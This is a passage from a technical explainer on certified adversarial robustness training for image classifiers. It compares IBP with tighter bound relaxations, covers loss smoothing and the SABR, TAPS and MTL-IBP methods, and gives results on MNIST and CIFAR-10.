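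*Lipschitz Thinking* describes a more optimistic measurement by Prach and Lampert, in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, adding a million generated images to the original 50,000, which is more than four doublings, should have raised certified accuracy by over 20 points. That is about four times the largest gain that *Raising the Bar* reports, so either generated images help much less than real ones or the benefit levels off as the training set grows.

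### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

The images themselves could also limit robustness. If two images of different classes have overlapping perturbation balls, no classifier can be robust on both, as the example of the uniformly grey image showed. If the two images are within ε of each other, a classifier that is robust on one must misclassify the other.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) uses this idea to derive an upper limit on certified accuracy. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. It is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class, for example because a low-resolution camera has lost the detail that distinguishes them. Requiring robustness spreads each class over the perturbation balls around its images, so the classes overlap more and the minimum error rises.

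Relaxing the definition of robustness reduces its conflict with accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies classifiers that are allowed to change their prediction on a small part of the perturbation ball. It derives a minimum error for these classifiers, which corresponds to the minimum error under strict robustness over a much smaller ball.

A limit of this kind applies to every robust classifier, provably robust or not. It may explain why no method reaches 100%, but it cannot easily explain why certified training does worse than adversarial training on the same images. The data could account for the whole difference at ε = 8/255 only if the best adversarially trained network, which has 74% attack accuracy, were robust on no more than about 42% of the images. The PGD network's clean accuracy of 88.67% at ε = 2/255 also shows that resisting strong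 attacks doesn't require losing 10 or 20 points on unaltered images.

The conflict more plausibly explains the few remaining failures on MNIST. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods and found that 93 of 10,000 digits were not certified under any of them at ε = 0.1, and 452 at ε = 0.3. A larger ball creates more overlap between classes, which would explain the increase, but it also loosens IBP bounds. The EDAC network, which was trained without a certificate in its loss, failed on 498 digits under attack at ε = 0.3. If these are largely the same digits as the 452, the images are a more likely cause than the certificates.

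## Why do tighter bounds often train worse models, and what is done instead?

Networks trained with tighter relaxations often end up with fewer certified inputs than those trained with IBP, the loosest relaxation in common use. This is surprising. A loose certificate penalises harmless parts of a network during training, so a tighter one should produce a better model.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared IBP with four tighter relaxations:

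- **hBox** treats linear layers and stable neurons exactly, but gives each unstable neuron a fixed range, as IBP does.
- **DeepZ** is another name for the parallelogram relaxation.
- **CROWN** has the same upper line as DeepZ. Its lower line is either 0 or the neuron's input, whichever leaves the smaller area.
- **CROWN-IBP** applies CROWN only to the final output.

They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of the five relaxations at ε = 0.3, then certified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it. To measure tightness, they ran all five relaxations on one normally trained network and recorded how many digits each certified as ε grew. Relaxations that certified more digits got higher tightness scores.

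| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP gave the best result in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion MNIST, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

The comparison with hBox suggests that the problem is in the training process. Jovanović and colleagues proved that hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every input that IBP certifies on the same network. Running hBox on the IBP-trained network would therefore have certified at least 86.8% of the digits, which means that weights that good existed but training with hBox did not find them.

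### Bounds that jump

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that follow the slope of the loss. It works well only if the slope is a good guide to the loss at nearby weights. For some relaxations it is not, as a network with one unit and one adjustable weight shows. Let the margin be

1 + ReLU(s + w), for s between −1 and 1.

For any w up to 1, the worst-case margin is exactly 1. When w lies between −1 and 1 the unit is unstable, and CROWN chooses its lower line as follows:

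1. If w is at most 0, the lower line is 0 and the bound is 1.
2. If w is above 0, the lower line is s + w. This is lowest at s = −1, so the bound is w.

As w rises past 0, the bound drops from 1 to 0 and the loss jumps from 0.31 to 0.69, although the network is just as robust. At w = 0.1, the bound has a slope of 1, so training raises w and moves away from the much better bound just below 0. IBP gives the exact answer, 1, on both sides of 0.

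hBox has jumps of a different kind. Suppose a network subtracts one copy of ReLU(s + w) from another, so the result is always 0. While the units are unstable, hBox gives each a range from 0 to 1 + w, and the lower bound on the difference is −1 − w. This approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both units become permanently on, hBox treats them exactly, and the bound jumps to 0. But below 1 the slope pushes w down, away from the jump. IBP has no jump here because its bound stays at −2 when w exceeds 1. The extra tightness of hBox is what creates the discontinuity.

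In a large network, any neuron can cause such a jump when a change in the weights shifts its range past a switching point. Jovanović and colleagues proved that the bounds of IBP and DeepZ never jump.

### Bounds that bend

DeepZ's bound never jumps as the weights change, yet DeepZ had the lowest certified accuracy in the MNIST comparison. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to *sensitivity*, meaning how complicated the bound can become as a function of the weights. For an unstable neuron with input range l to u, DeepZ uses lines with slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights. In the one-unit example, this produces the bound (1 + w²)/2 when w is between −1 and 1, which is lowest at w = 0. If training starts with w just below 0, it raises the bound by lowering w until the unit is permanently off.

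One such curve does little harm, but each layer multiplies and adds ratios from earlier layers. The researchers shifted the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and worked out the highest possible power of δ in the final bound. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so the bound consists of straight pieces. For DeepZ and CROWN with two hidden layers of 100 units, the researchers' formula gives an upper limit of 60,000. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

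Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, found a related pattern by tracking the loss during training on CIFAR-10 as ε rose gradually to 8/255. CAP, which gives the same bounds as DeepZ, began with a loss of 0.85, compared with 1.64 for IBP. By the end IBP was ahead, with a best test error of 73.19%, compared with 73.91% for CAP and 75.82% for CROWN-IBP. The loss varied much more along the direction of each training step for CAP and CROWN-IBP, the two tighter methods, than for IBP.

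Their theory explains part of this difference. A linear relaxation bounds the margin by a weighted sum of the pixel values, whose coefficients change with the network's weights. This can make the loss gradient change abruptly from one step to the next. IBP's final bound is a constant, so it has no such coefficients. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover relaxations with jumps, because it assumes that the other parts of the bound vary smoothly with the weights.

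Lee and colleagues also built a relaxation with tight bounds and a smoother loss, which had a test error of 70.92%, the lowest of the four. They note that CAP tends to do best at small perturbations such as ε = 2/255, so the paradox mainly affects training at larger ones.

### Adding jumps on purpose

The five relaxations differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of jumps. Jovanović and colleagues therefore loosened IBP in controlled ways. In one version, they widened every range by a fixed amount ω at each end before each ReLU layer. In others, they widened each end by an amount between 0 and ω that jumped as the range shifted. The versions with jumps were always tighter than the version with fixed widening. The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST for ω = 2, averaged over four runs.

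| Version of IBP | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steady widening | 73.4% |
| Few jumps | 78.3% |
| 100 times as many jumps | 68.0% |
| 300 times as many | 24.9% |
| 1,000 times as many | 11.3% |

The extra tightness helped when there were few jumps, but with many jumps, training collapsed to about the accuracy of a network that gives every digit the same label. At ω = 0.01, the jumps were tiny and all versions reached 85% to 86%. This is direct evidence that jumps can ruin training, although these artificial jumps may be more frequent or larger than CROWN's.

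Repairing the tighter relaxations proved difficult. Always using the neuron's input as CROWN's lower line removes the switch between two lines but creates a new jump where the neuron turns permanently off. Using the same line for neurons that are off removes that jump but makes the bound much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than CROWN, and none of the modifications the researchers tried outperformed IBP.

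### Smoothing the loss

Another remedy keeps the tight relaxation but changes the optimisation. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the current ones. They prove that this average is continuous and smooth for any loss that does not grow too fast.

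In the one-unit example, the CROWN bound has a slope of 1 at w = 0.1, so training moves away from the better side of the jump. Averaging the bound with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the slope to about −1.6, so training moves towards the better side. If w is above about 0.17, training still moves the wrong way. A larger standard deviation would let the smoothing work farther from the jump, but too large a value flattens the loss until the real minimum disappears.

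The exact average is too hard to compute, so the researchers used two approximations:

- **PGPE** adds a random shift to the weights, subtracts the same shift, and compares the two losses. It does this for many shifts and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. It never needs the slope of the bound.
- **RGS** computes the ordinary gradient at a few randomly shifted weights, two in these experiments, and averages the results. It is up to 40 times faster.

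They tested PGPE on a three-layer network with fewer than 7,000 parameters and verified every result with the branch-and-bound tool MN-BaB. The table shows certified accuracy for IBP and for CROWN, which the paper calls DeepPoly.

| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
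| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN did better than IBP in all four settings, as the explanation predicts. But PGPE lowered IBP's results by three to four points, so part of the reversal came from IBP getting worse. CROWN with PGPE scored 0.30 and 1.26 points higher than ordinary IBP training at the smaller perturbations, and about three points or more lower at the larger ones. Unlike the ordinary runs, the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks, which may account for some of the difference.

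RGS made it possible to train larger networks. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, IBP reached 45.36% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP 53.81% and CROWN with RGS 54.91%. On a wider version, CROWN with RGS reached 59.34% and MTL-IBP 56.36%. CROWN without smoothing reached 53.16% on the first network, so most of its lead over IBP came from the tighter bound alone, and the paradox was absent in this setting even without smoothing.

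At ε = 8/255, CROWN with RGS reached 25.25%, compared with 29.12% for IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised it to 29.25%, still slightly below MTL-IBP's 29.62%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations make so many neurons unstable that a network needs IBP's strong restrictions to be verifiable. If so, IBP does well at this ε partly because its bounds are loose.

The researchers do not know whether jumps, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox. The success of RGS adds to the uncertainty, because averaging gradients does not reveal a jump. In the one-unit example, RGS averages slopes of 0 and 1 to get about 0.84 at w = 0.1, so training still moves away from the better side. The gains from RGS must therefore come at least partly from something other than removing discontinuities.

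Computing time is the main practical obstacle. On one graphics processor, training the five-layer CIFAR-10 network took an hour with IBP and a little over three with MTL-IBP. CROWN with RGS took 2.2 processor-hours for each pass through the data, or about 350 for the full schedule of 160 passes. Most of that time goes to computing the CROWN bounds, since RGS itself only doubles the computation. The researchers considered CNN-7, the usual architecture for the best results, too large for this method.

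### Training on a bound that is not valid

Most designers instead keep IBP and apply it less heavily. The resulting loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it is no longer a valid bound. After training, they run a sound verifier on the network. SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP are three widely used methods that follow this plan.

**SABR**, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Certified Training*, applies IBP to a small part of the perturbation ball:

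1. Run PGD to find a damaging input.
2. Choose a box around it with radius λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. If the box sticks out of the perturbation ball, move it inside.
4. Carry the box through the network with IBP and compute the loss from the resulting bound.

The setting λ controls how cautious the method is. At λ = 1 it is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. For the network g with adjustable weight w, suppose PGD stops at s = −0.6 and λ is 0.1. The box runs from −0.7 to −0.5, where both units are off, so the bound is 0.3 for every w. This is the true worst-case margin, and since changing w does not improve the bound, the bound does not push training to shrink this harmless weight.

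Shrinking the box reduces slack more than proportionally. Most neurons in a trained network are off, and a small box leaves them off, so they add no width to the ranges. A larger box switches some of them on. Müller and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the average output width of a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with its input width.

SABR's loss also conflicts less with clean accuracy than IBP's does. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the researchers measured how closely the gradient of each training loss aligned with that of the ordinary loss. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, SABR scored 0.81 and IBP 0.56, each measured on the network trained with that method.

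**TAPS** divides the network by depth. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, describe it as follows:

1. Split the network into a first and a second part.
2. Carry the whole perturbation ball through the first part with IBP, which gives a range for every value at the split.
3. Use PGD to search within those ranges for values that make the second part misclassify, with a separate search for each wrong class.
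4. Compute the loss from the margins that the searches find.

The overestimate from IBP and the underestimate from PGD partly cancel. Moving the split so that PGD handles more ReLU layers makes the loss less pessimistic, and leaving PGD none gives ordinary IBP training. Mao and colleagues also multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss, which gives them a second setting, the weight of each loss in the gradient.

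Training also has to adjust the first part of the network, but PGD's result has no well-defined slope with respect to the ranges it searched. TAPS treats each value PGD finds as if it were attached to the nearer end of its range, fully at that end and not at all at the midpoint. COLT, an older method with a similar split, lacks such a connection and trains the network in stages, which took almost two days for a four-layer network.

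Mao and colleagues used an exact solver on small MNIST networks to compare each method's loss with the true worst-case loss. SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's.

**MTL-IBP**, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, is the simplest of the three. It computes both losses for the whole network and mixes them:

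(1 − α) × PGD loss + α × IBP loss

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP training. On CIFAR-10, the best compromise between clean and certified accuracy came from α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, and from α around 0.5 at ε = 8/255.

### Why the final certificate remains valid

A certificate is a proof about a finished network. The verifier computes it from the weights, an image and ε, so its validity does not depend on the training method. Training with an invalid bound can therefore produce a bad network without making its certificates false.

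The vulnerable network f, whose narrow drop PGD usually misses, shows the difference. If SABR places its box around s = 0.2, the bound is 0.8 and the loss is low. MTL-IBP with α = 0.05 also favours f, giving it an average loss of 0.44 compared with 0.49 for the robust network g. A sound verifier will still fail to certify f afterwards, because f misclassifies some inputs inside the perturbation ball.

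Better training losses thus make the network harder to verify. In the example with w, IBP training alone drives the weight to 0, but with MTL-IBP at α = 0.05 it grows to about 2.3. This raises the margin at s = 0 from 0.3 to about 1.5. The worst-case margin is still 0.3, but the IBP bound is now about −2.0 and the triangle bound about −0.3, so both certificates fail. Branch and bound proves the network robust with a single split at s = 0.

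Full-sized networks behave the same way. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different values of λ and verified each with three methods. At λ = 1, the choice of verifier made little difference. As λ fell, the share that IBP could certify dropped quickly, even though IBP was part of the training. The share certified by branch and bound rose at first, because the networks were becoming more accurate, and then fell when they became too hard to verify. Measured with IBP bounds at ε = 2/255, 1.18% of neurons were unstable after IBP training, 3.67% after SABR and 65.5% after PGD training.

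Mao and colleagues measured the verification time directly on MNIST at ε = 0.3, by varying the weight of the TAPS loss relative to the IBP loss:

| Training loss | Average verification time per image | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP only | 2.3 s | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% |
| TAPS weight 5 | 6.9 s | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% |
| TAPS weight 10 | 15.7 s | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% |
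| TAPS weight 20 | 73.7 s | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% |
| TAPS only | 817.1 s | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% |

The last two rows cover only the part of the test set that the verifier processed in two days. From the first row to the last, attack accuracy rises by about one point, while certified accuracy falls by more than 75 points. The networks were probably about equally robust, but the verifier could not prove robustness for most of the inputs it tried on the last one.

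Verification time matters even more after deployment, because every new input needs its own proof. For a network trained with IBP, a single fast pass is often enough. A network trained with a small λ or α may need a branch-and-bound search that takes minutes and can still time out, as some searches did on Kaulen's MTL-IBP networks.

### Does a more accurate loss train a better model?

Müller et al. designed SABR, and Mao et al. designed TAPS, on the assumption that a loss closer to the true worst case trains a better network. De Palma et al. tested this assumption on CIFAR-10. They held out a fifth of the training images and trained networks with losses of varying pessimism. To estimate the worst-case loss, they ran branch and bound on 100 of the held-out images for 15 seconds per wrong class.

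The most accurate loss did not produce the best network. At ε = 2/255, the best networks came from losses above the branch-and-bound estimate. That estimate is never below the true worst-case loss, so those losses must have exceeded it too. At ε = 8/255, the best networks came from losses below the estimate. This is weaker evidence, because the estimate may be too high, and losses below it could still be close to the true worst case.

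De Palma and colleagues argue that the key is to be able to adjust how conservative the training loss is, continuously from adversarial to IBP training. SABR and MTL-IBP both allow this, as do two variants, one that mixes the margins and one that mixes the logarithms of the losses. All four performed similarly after careful tuning. In a later comparison, Kaulen and colleagues found that SABR generally had higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP higher certified accuracy.

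This finding suggests that some looseness in the training bound helps, perhaps because it makes the network easier to verify. The best amount depends on ε and on the verifier, and a stronger verifier should allow less.

### Tighter training bounds since 2025

IBP is still the standard choice for training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* places it at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes the usual practice as training with IBP, then using tighter bounds for branch and bound.

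Researchers also continue to work on tighter training bounds. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites set-based training, which Koller and colleagues introduced in 2025. This method propagates more precise shapes than boxes through the network during training, but requires more computation.

PGPE needs only the value of a bound, not its slope, so in principle it can train directly on branch-and-bound results. Balauca and colleagues suggest this for very small networks in safety-critical systems, such as aircraft control. They did not try branch and bound, but they trained a network of about 1,100 parameters with α-CROWN, whose bounds are tighter than CROWN's. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, certified accuracy was 85.15%, compared with 85.00% for CROWN with PGPE and 82.46% for ordinary IBP training. Switching from CROWN to α-CROWN more than tripled the processor time for each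 pass through the data.
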